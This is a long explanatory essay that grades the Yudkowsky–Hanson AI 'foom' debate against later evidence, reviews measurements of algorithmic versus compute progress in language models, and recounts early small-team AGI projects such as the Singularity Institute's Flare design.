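Several commenters would have graded this claim in Yudkowsky's favor. They pointed out that averaging works only if the networks had the same starting point and early training, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch. One was surprised by how much finished work companies throw away, and thought someone who believed Hanson would be especially surprised. Yudkowsky had given a reason for this in 2008, arguing that the cheaper computing becomes, the easier it is to share the raw data and let each system do its own learning. Another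 commenter replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4. That does pass on skills, but as data, which Yudkowsky had always thought people could share.

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could buy learned content off the shelf and plug it into a new system. A developer can now come close by downloading a trained model and building on it. But Yudkowsky's apple example was about swapping internal concepts between separately trained models, and companies do not combine models that way. Hanson should probably win this claim by a smaller margin than 1a3orn gave him.

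He has a stronger case on algorithms. 1a3orn points out that a real improvement to the Transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a recent example. Three changes to the Transformer helped the Chinese company DeepSeek build V3, the best open model of its kind at the time, with a tenth of the compute used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Anyone else training a Transformer could read DeepSeek's papers and try the same changes.

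If improvements stayed with the project that made them, leads should lengthen. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of language models' abilities for about a year after March 2023. Of the models that led after it, OpenAI's o1 held first place longest, for slightly more than three months. This fits Hanson's view, but it cannot show what would happen once an AI did most of the improving itself.

A commenter made the same objection to the verdict. Yudkowsky may have meant an AI's changes to its own code, rather than discoveries by human researchers. He wrote that such changes would not spread between AGI projects if the projects still had "completely incommensurable architectures" when the takeoff began. The projects have since become much more alike, so the rest of the prediction remains untested. But he treated such different architectures as the normal case, so anyone who relied on him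 would not have expected the projects to become this similar.

### A mind on a 1996 desktop

Yudkowsky made his boldest statement about hardware in a comment on one of Hanson's posts. He thought Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed to match a human brain, and suspected that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He thought a superintelligent designer might manage with something substantially smaller.

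His reason was that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and he thought such slow parts must make the brain's algorithms very inefficient. He called the figure a "very rough eyeball estimate" with "no real numbers behind it", so it would be unfair to treat it as a calculation. But it fits the rest of the book, where he repeatedly treated algorithms as more important than hardware.

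Hanson wrote less about hardware. In 2011 he said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures deserved only a little of the credit for recent successes. AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually seen as the start of deep learning's rise, appeared a year later. Its makers trained it in about a week on graphics chips, which let them use a much larger network than they otherwise could have. 1a3orn thought this mattered more than any particular algorithm in AlexNet, and that the growth of compute over the next eight years would have astonished anyone who believed Yudkowsky.

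Commenters raised two objections. The first was that Yudkowsky had estimated the compute needed to run a mind, whereas most of the compute goes into training one, and by 2023 a laptop could run a decent language model. 1a3orn replied that the laptop models were much worse than the large ones, and that Yudkowsky had implied a mind that could keep learning. The second objection, which can't be tested, was that researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with the computers they had if somebody had sent them the Transformer paper.

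Yudkowsky later said that researchers use so much compute because of their own "cognitive limitations", not because computer science requires it. He may be right about what is possible, in which case no amount of spending by real companies could count against the 1996 estimate. But his forecast of what real researchers would need still looks wrong.

In 2023 one commenter asked whether it would be a big win for Yudkowsky if a small model matched a previous-generation model ten times its size, using a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek's V3 met the compute half of that test, using a tenth of Llama 3's. Epoch AI finds that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Hanson therefore gave algorithms too little credit. The verdict on compute stands, because V3 still needed far more than any desktop could supply.

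### Two claims without a clear winner

1a3orn did not give a firm verdict on how much an AI needs accumulated human knowledge. In 2011 Hanson imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would outcompete them because it has much more accumulated culture to draw on. Yudkowsky compared humans with other animals, which had a head start of millions of years. He argued that humans overtook them because human brains have a better architecture.

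In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his view, because the DeepMind program had learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson if language models are a better guide to general AI than Go programs are, but was unsure whether they are.

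We now have less reason to be unsure. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, a prediction market about a set of very hard mathematics problems, closed at the start of 2026. According to its answers, the best system on these problems up to then was a Transformer from OpenAI's GPT family, with broad general knowledge. Newer models also learn by practising on problems, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, but they start from networks trained on human text. This evidence shifts the grade on this claim towards Hanson, though it doesn't rule out an AI that needs human knowledge to begin with and outgrows it later.

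They also disagreed, as they had in 1998, about whether AI needed a few large insights or many small ones. By 2011 Yudkowsky put the number at "about ten", or perhaps only one or two important ones. 1a3orn thought the actual work looked more like Hanson's many small steps, citing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had credited GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the Transformer's main idea was very simple and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mostly in compute and engineering.

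DeepSeek's result does not settle this either. If its three techniques produced the whole tenfold saving, each contributed a factor of slightly more than two, which is about the size of the insights Hanson had imagined but doubted. But all three refined a design that a whole industry was already using.

### A simpler design than either man expected

Yudkowsky has said that he came out of the debate better than Hanson, mainly because AI systems became so general. In a later discussion with Ngo, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he said Hanson had not thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. He also recalled arguing that humans can design cars even though they have no special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the book and could not find that argument.

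The book does contain a related prediction. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with roughly human ability in biology research would need a whole mind behind it, and that such a mind could learn many other jobs too. He compared a highly specialised AI to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He also rejected a future in which many AIs each had good sense in one field and matched a human's range only collectively. Today's general-purpose models fit this prediction well, and he deserves credit for it. But he was predicting breadth, and a mind with broad abilities could still have a very complicated design.

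Yudkowsky has conceded that he expected too much complexity. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and how fast such systems improve with more compute. He thought this put reality even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. That is reasonable as far as architecture goes, but the improvement from compute supports Hanson.

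1a3orn's grading also leaves out what Yudkowsky had written about neural networks. When an acquaintance asked whether he was using them, he answered, "I think emphatically not." In December 2008 he listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first, which is the closest of the five to what companies actually did, was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He accepted that two of the others, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources, but he did not say the same of the first. Together with Hanson's remark about "pure fantasy", this passage suggests that deep learning would have surprised followers of either man.

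### Why graders still disagree

Hanson said in 2008 that scoring a list of old predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil would require a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts of the same things. His debate with Yudkowsky provides competing forecasts but mostly lacks probabilities, so a grader has to guess how confident each man was.

Counting verdicts does not help much. Hanson leads three to two, but both his wins on sharing depend largely on developers having settled on similar neural networks. If those two wins count as one, the score is tied, and the result depends on how much compute matters relative to Cyc. 1a3orn gave compute slightly more weight, which seems right because the claim about compute concerned the direction of the whole field, while Cyc was one project.

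Much of the wording is also ambiguous. "Few insights" might mean that the finished AI will have an elegant design, or that a few people will make all the important discoveries. Yudkowsky does better on the first reading and Hanson on the second. One reader who went back to the book thought Yudkowsky had done better overall, despite his dismissal of large, simple networks. Another commenter credited Yudkowsky for predicting general architectures and short timelines, and Hanson for predicting the role of compute, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. A later reviewer compared such predictions to astrology because people were still arguing over how they had turned out.

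The debate would be easier to grade if Hanson and Yudkowsky had worded their predictions more exactly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took up the case for gradual change, predicted that world output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Economic statistics could one day prove that prediction wrong. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

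Few claims in the 2008 posts are as easy to check, but Yudkowsky did list some things he did not expect to happen. One was that programmers would push an AI to human level and somewhat beyond with little self-modification, and that it would then keep improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. He has since said that AI might stay at roughly that level "for a while" before any such explosion.

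## What measurements and experiments say drove progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle how much algorithms mattered, partly because they had no unit for comparing a better algorithm with a faster computer. Researchers who study language models now use compute as that unit. They estimate how much compute an improvement saves, then compare the saving with the growth in compute over the same years. Their estimates come from statistics on published models and from experiments on small ones, and they cover the training of language models much better than the rest of AI.

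### Ideas measured in compute

Compute-equivalent gain measures algorithmic progress as the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this factor as f(C), where C is the compute the old training method needs and C/f(C) is the compute the new method needs to match it.

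They write the gain as a function because it may depend on C. One idea might save everybody a factor of 1.2. Another, a scale-dependent innovation, might save a student with a single graphics card a factor of 5 and a large company a factor of 500. Earlier studies mostly assumed that a gain was the same at every scale, and much depends on that assumption.

The easiest way to estimate efficiency gains is to compare published models. If a model uses 27 times less compute to match the score of one released three years earlier, training became three times more efficient each year. With few models to compare, the estimate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from 2025, when GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, training would become 5^12, or about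 244 million, times more efficient each year.

### Four orders of magnitude against seven

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a larger sample in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. As Gundlach and colleagues summarise it, they fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over roughly the same period, the raw compute used for training grew about ten million times.

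Gains of this sort multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of the algorithmic gain, 22,000, is about 4.3, and that of the compute gain, ten million, is 7. Algorithms therefore account for about 38% of the total and compute for about 62%. By this count, Hanson was right in 2011 to put hardware first.

The 38% figure is uncertain because the fitted model assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. Some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and those laboratories may also have more compute, so gains from compute can be counted as gains from algorithms, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that efficiency may have grown as much as nine times more slowly than the 2024 study estimated. Anson Ho, who led that study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal"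 in Epoch AI's essay.

A newer estimate from the same group avoids part of the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k·log F + b, where F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps when nothing else changes, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share one recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

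The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of twenty. The full range runs from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. The formula also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

In 2026 Ho's best guess was that methods become ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and fifty. Such numbers seemed fishy to him because GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies that V3's methods are about a million times more efficient. But the two models have similar designs, and nobody can list inventions that would together account for a millionfold gain.

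### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues used ablation to look for the changes that drove progress. Ablation means removing a component, or swapping it for an older version, and measuring what gets worse. They started with a small, modern Transformer and changed one thing at a time: how the network encodes word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, which function each artificial neuron applies, and how the training procedure adjusts the network's weights. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen.

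Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. One would expect this if several of the changes partly fix the same weakness.

The researchers did not test every improvement themselves. From other people's work, they took a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by the 7.9 from their own experiments, these come to about 76. The statistical estimate was 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

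### Two changes that pay more at scale

The missing factor could come from ideas that help more as compute grows, because tests on small models would undervalue them. Gundlach and colleagues found two candidates for such ideas.

The larger one is the change of architecture in 2017, from the LSTM (long short-term memory) to the Transformer. The LSTM, which two German researchers published in 1997, had been the standard network for language. It reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Each new word changes that summary, so information from the first sentence can be lost. A Transformer keeps all the earlier words available and, for each new one, calculates which are relevant. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

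Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to how the loss of each fell with compute. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They took this part to be 1.9 and found that the rest shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a Transformer. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. A Transformer without four of the later refinements had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. So the refinements improve efficiency by about the same factor at every size, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size.

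The other candidate is a correction to a rule for dividing added compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into size, so that ten times the compute would go to a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to show that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. The old rule came from runs too small to reveal the error. Following it wastes little compute in small runs but more as runs get larger.

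Extending both curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

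Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total is still below 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, inventions they left out, or errors in their own curves.

Those errors could be large. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Reaching 2023 meant extending the curves over four or five orders of magnitude of compute. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since the field spent years learning how to train large Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because the two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

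If the ranking is right, the 38% credited to algorithms needs to be re-examined. Someone experimenting with little compute would have gained a factor of about 76 from all the new ideas and data, which is 1.9 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude, or about 17 of the 38 percentage points. Most of the other 21 points seem to need both the ideas and the compute, and there is no more a correct way to divide them than to divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for someone working at 10^16 operations, algorithms improved by a factor of only about 20 in a decade, while hardware improved by a factor of about 32.

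In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Christiano used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute used by the winner, Fritz, while modern hardware would have made Fritz's compute well over 1,000 times cheaper. By that measure, hardware looks far more important. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, however, because the old program hardly improves with more compute. Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the foom book, argued in the same comments that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, and that much new software consists of ways to use the new hardware.

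Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, doubted that this was a complete explanation. She asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program with hand-written replies, could compete with GPT-3 "however we scale them up". They could not, so the compute-equivalent gain from one to the other is infinite or meaningless. The same is true of most designs that members of the early lists had in mind. Compute-equivalent gains can rank ideas within the family of programs that learn from large amounts of data, but they leave out the field's decision to work on that family at all, which may have been the most important idea.

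### How much of it was data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they could not measure the effect of better text. Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress do include that effect. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the progress labeled algorithmic actually comes from better data.

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who runs an interview podcast, and his co-author Han tested the idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected a published training recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was the open model OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset held about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest draws on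 scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Loss isn't useful for comparing models trained on different texts, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests.

At 10^19 operations, the newer data were worth a factor of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. These gains also overlap. The two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's annual rate of 1.57 for both changes together compounds to only about 15 over six years.

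Their comparison begins in 2019 with a model that was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest item in Gundlach's table. The two results are fairly consistent. The switch to the Transformer made a very large difference, and in the years after it, better data improved efficiency more than further design changes did.

It is less clear whether data matter as much for large models. Patel and Han trained small models, and they point out that a small network has little capacity to waste on bad data, while a large one can perhaps absorb everything. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites work in which filtering stopped being useful once there was enough compute. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of larger models. Nvidia had trained models with eight billion adjustable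 numbers on a trillion tokens from each of three datasets, which takes nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with the best dataset and 53.2 with the worst, a bigger difference than the paper's own improvement to the architecture made. So good data still matter at that size, but because all three datasets were recent, the comparison does not show how much data have improved since 2019.

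Some of the gain from data comes from compute used earlier. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

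OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides that 600-fold cost reduction into guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 for better data. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, and says he has never trained a language model. Only the total was measured, but the order of his guesses agrees with Patel and Han, who measured data and design separately.

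Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data. If so, Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better than his example, Cyc.

### Learning by trial, and thinking for longer

Most of these figures describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, a growing share of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way also perform better when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute each time they run.

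The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from training done after pretraining. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm this. Patel and Han also say that reinforcement learning produced so many of the last two years' gains that the speed of pretraining is no longer the most important question. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the first reasoning models' advantage was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run.

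The tenfold gain can't be credited to new insight alone, because the basic method is decades old. Millidge argues that it began to work once pretrained models were good enough to solve some of the problems by luck or habit, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Forethought's review agrees that this sort of learning seems to work poorly or not at all below a certain model size, but notes that nobody has measured a curve like the one for Transformers.

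The compute spent on answering may be scale-dependent too. Tillman (2026) says in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they used for any single task in training. Estimates of training efficiency and counts of training compute don't capture that, so the 38% and 62% describe an earlier period better than they describe 2026. But Epoch AI also reports that capabilities rose over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent ideas do.

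### Could AI researchers manage without more chips?

Yudkowsky's case for foom assumed that an AI could find improvements in its own design and run them on the hardware it already had. As companies hand more of their research to AI, how much each driver contributed to past progress also matters for predicting future progress. Economists use a number, r, for how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, r is 2. When r is above 1, each round of improvement by AI systems doing the research comes faster than the last, and when r is below 1, the process slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

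Ho thinks these estimates contain two mistakes with opposite effects on r. They assume that efficiency has grown about threefold a year, which he considers too low, and this makes r too low. They also credit researchers with gains that came from running existing ideas on more compute, which makes r too high. He now thinks an explosion in software alone is less likely than he did before, though he still gives about a 15% chance to an increase of five orders of magnitude in one year.

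Forethought estimated how fast progress would have been if compute had stayed fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it found that efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the compute actually used, but would have grown only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. The review also cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models gain more at larger scales, by up to 20 times, which would make small-scale progress look slower still.

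It concludes that if each level of compute makes different ideas available, the ideas available at today's level may be much better or much worse than past ones, and history is a poor guide to them. Better data could also be a way around the shortage of chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han quote, notes that people improved datasets largely by trying things and seeing what worked, which AIs doing research could do quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise predicts that a lack of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

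These arguments extrapolate from the past to an unprecedented situation. A direct test would give AI researchers a fixed stock of chips for a year and measure how much more efficient their training became. Until someone publishes such a result, the arguments are a fairly weak reason to doubt that software alone would be enough.

### The insight claim, twenty-five years on

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought a few ideas produced large gains while most failed, and Hanson thought many small improvements added up. On the narrow question of how unequal the ideas were, the experimental results support Yudkowsky's view. One change of architecture accounts for 72% of the measured gain, and the dozens of refinements since 2017 account for very little.

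His win is modest for two reasons. The Transformer combined parts that other people had invented earlier, so treating it as a single insight is partly a choice about how to count. Compute-equivalent gains also don't capture the purpose of many small inventions. Patel and Han argue that most work on model design served to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs from breaking down and by spreading them over thousands of chips. A technique that saves no compute in a small model may make a large one possible. Such techniques are close to the know-how that Hanson thought a programmer needed years to learn.

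The insight claim held that a few ideas mattered most, and that they mattered more than hardware or data. The evidence is against the second part. Suppose somebody had posted every improvement in Gundlach's experiments to the Extropians list in the late 1990s. A desktop computer running 100 million operations a second would have taken nearly four months to perform 10^15 operations. At that scale, the improvements together were worth a factor of about eight over an LSTM, so anyone who used them would have had only a slightly better toy model.

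Researchers working at that scale would probably also not have noticed how good the ideas were. An invention that saves a factor of eight in a small test looks much like many others, some of which stop working in larger tests. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In 2002 Leitl claimed, without an example from AI, that the first use of big machines is to find out how to use them. The Transformer and Chinchilla are good examples. For the ideas that mattered most, compute and understanding complemented each other, whereas Yudkowsky had treated compute as a costly substitute for understanding.

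### The case for a cheap algorithm nobody has found

This verdict covers only the ideas that people have already had, and Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the most important one is still missing. He expects somebody to find a learning algorithm that reaches human level with a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train such an AI and to run it at human speed. This idea descends directly from what Yudkowsky wrote about a desktop computer in 1996.

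His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which is made of about a hundred million similar units. He regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. He argues that the genome is too small to hold a complicated design, and that the same design that served people on the savannah later let them invent farming and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence, which neuroscientists have not yet worked out. He thinks language models belong to a different and much worse class of algorithm, and that people make up for this with huge amounts of compute, data and labour.

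The measurements partly support Byrnes. If progress comes mostly from rare changes of architecture, another may come, and nobody could forecast the new architecture's efficiency from the current one's curves, just as nobody could have forecast the Transformer's from the LSTM's. Byrnes also sees the history of language models since 2018 as one big idea followed by less than a tenfold gain in the core learning algorithms. He concludes that researchers take little time to get close to the best a given approach can do, and would do so again with a new one.

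The measurements also create a difficulty for Byrnes, who needs an idea that gives an enormous gain at small scale. The largest gain anyone has measured at that scale is about eightfold. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* adds that several rival architectures, including RWKV and Mamba, now match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same limit. Another reader answered that the limit might belong to the whole approach, which is Byrnes's point. The existence of the brain doesn't settle how much compute is needed either. A third commenter estimated that a brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. If that is the right comparison, experiments on the scale of a human life have only just become affordable, and the algorithm is considerably more expensive than Byrnes thinks.

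Byrnes's argument also depends on language models falling short, because otherwise the field would have no reason to change course. He wrote that learning to imitate human text has a ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that no later training, including reinforcement learning, would take such models to superintelligence. One reader asked whether reinforcement learning could teach a strong pretrained model to solve problems that people cannot, since software that checks proofs can reward a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand. To the extent that this works, the ceiling is higher than Byrnes implied, though that would not be evidence for or against the existence of a more efficient algorithm.

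A candidate algorithm would be fairly easy to test. Its inventors could train it at several compute budgets between 10^15 and 10^18 operations and compare it with a well-tuned Transformer. Byrnes expects his algorithm to learn more from experience than from imitation, so predicting text would be an unfair test. A better one would be learning an unfamiliar game, or a small invented language, from a limited number of attempts. If Byrnes is right, the new algorithm should outperform the Transformer by a factor of hundreds or thousands, even at the smaller budgets.

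The prediction is much harder to test while no one has a candidate algorithm. Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away, and that the new approach will look irrelevant until at most two years before it surpasses people, so a lack of promising results now counts for little against him. His view of language models is easier to disprove. He said they would never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, so one clear case would prove that claim wrong. If no one finds the cheap algorithm, its existence will only gradually become less likely, as the price of a lifetime's worth of compute falls and more people can afford to look for it. The commenter who priced that compute expected it to cost $30,000 by about 2030.

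## Small teams: what became of the projects

If there is an algorithm for general intelligence that needs little computing power, a few people could build an AGI with it without a large company behind them. Several members of the early lists planned to do this, and three of them kept at it for years: Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, Ben Goertzel at Webmind and its successors, and Peter Voss at his company in California. None of them built an AGI, and today's leading systems draw little or nothing from their designs. Other small teams, using other methods, produced some of the biggest advances of the 2010s.

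### From an industry to a basement

In the best-known version of the idea, a few programmers have some deep new insights, retire to their basement, and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky called this "a brain in a box in a basement", borrowing the phrase. The page cited for this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) is in the transcript of Yudkowsky's live debate with Hanson, according to the contents list of their book, so Yudkowsky still expected something like this in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Garfinkel treats the passage as part of their 2008 debate.

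Yudkowsky had changed his mind about team size more than once before then. In late 1998, Leitl suggested that a team, rather than Yudkowsky alone, would produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be too sure of that." A year later he took nearly the opposite view, writing in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget and that "it'll take an industry". He wanted to start with a shared core program, at first an intelligent debugger, that companies would adopt because it made software cheaper to write. As more companies used it, more people would have a reason to improve it, until somebody could build a seed AI on top of it.

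This plan was closer to what happened than anything Yudkowsky later wrote about team size. Coding assistants are now among the AI industry's main products, and AI companies use them to build their next models. But he wrongly expected the program to need a huge amount of brilliant hand-written code.

Yudkowsky gave up the plan soon after founding the institute in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, he said he now understood seed AI better and that a private team might manage with fewer resources. In January 2001, he told the Extropians that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude, using an early version of his argument about slow neurons.

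Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked "Where is the beef?" and wanted to see the design, the funding plan and the staffing plan. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The institute still had to get tax-exempt status, turn the design into something engineers could work from, raise money and hire the engineers. Yudkowsky had earlier thought the project would need an industry and now thought it would need a few people, though no program had worked in the meantime.

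Other members were still arguing about team size in September 2005. On a separate list for people who hoped to build a seed AI, Michael Wilson wrote that he would not be surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with some programmers following instructions. He thought AGI designs were too hard to explain and too tightly connected for people to work on separate parts. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason in 2001 for wanting everyone on his team to understand the whole design deeply.

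Justin Corwin, who signed his message with the web address of Voss's company, disagreed and took the discussion to SL4. He pointed out that other people had designed Google's computer clusters, its file system and the software that spread work across thousands of machines, even though the company looked like one clever idea by two students. Those systems had shaped the company in ways its founders did not plan. He also thought that anyone working alone would eventually get stuck.

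Corwin was right about how companies build frontier AI. A language model has a fairly simple core, which one person can understand. Most of the work goes into data, chips, testing and keeping long training runs from breaking down, all of which separate groups can do. Wilson allowed for a team to build supporting systems, but he considered them a minor part of the job.

### The Singularity Institute's project

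In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would fund the project for three years. The money would pay for two developers, one to work on the Flare language and Yudkowsky himself to work on the AI. He doubted that two programmers could bring about the Singularity and hoped to expand to a couple of dozen staff.

In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with the sentence "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The following summer, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained how a team would turn the theory into a program. Under this plan, programmers would begin by writing symbols by hand, such as one for "three billiard balls", and working out in advance how the machine would combine them into a single thought. They would add symbols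 for "three", "four" and eventually "number", then delete "three" and put the AI in a simple simulated world where the idea was useful, to see whether it could form the symbol again for itself. Once it could string such thoughts together, it might learn tic-tac-toe. Later it would rewrite itself in machine code, and from then on the work would be more like teaching than programming.

Flare was meant to make the self-rewriting easier. A Flare program would store its code in the same labelled format as its data, so it could read and change both. A programmer could attach a test of how well a piece of code worked, and a rule such as that the code must not affect anything outside itself. The AI could then try a change, reject it if it broke the rule, and use the test to see whether the change had helped.

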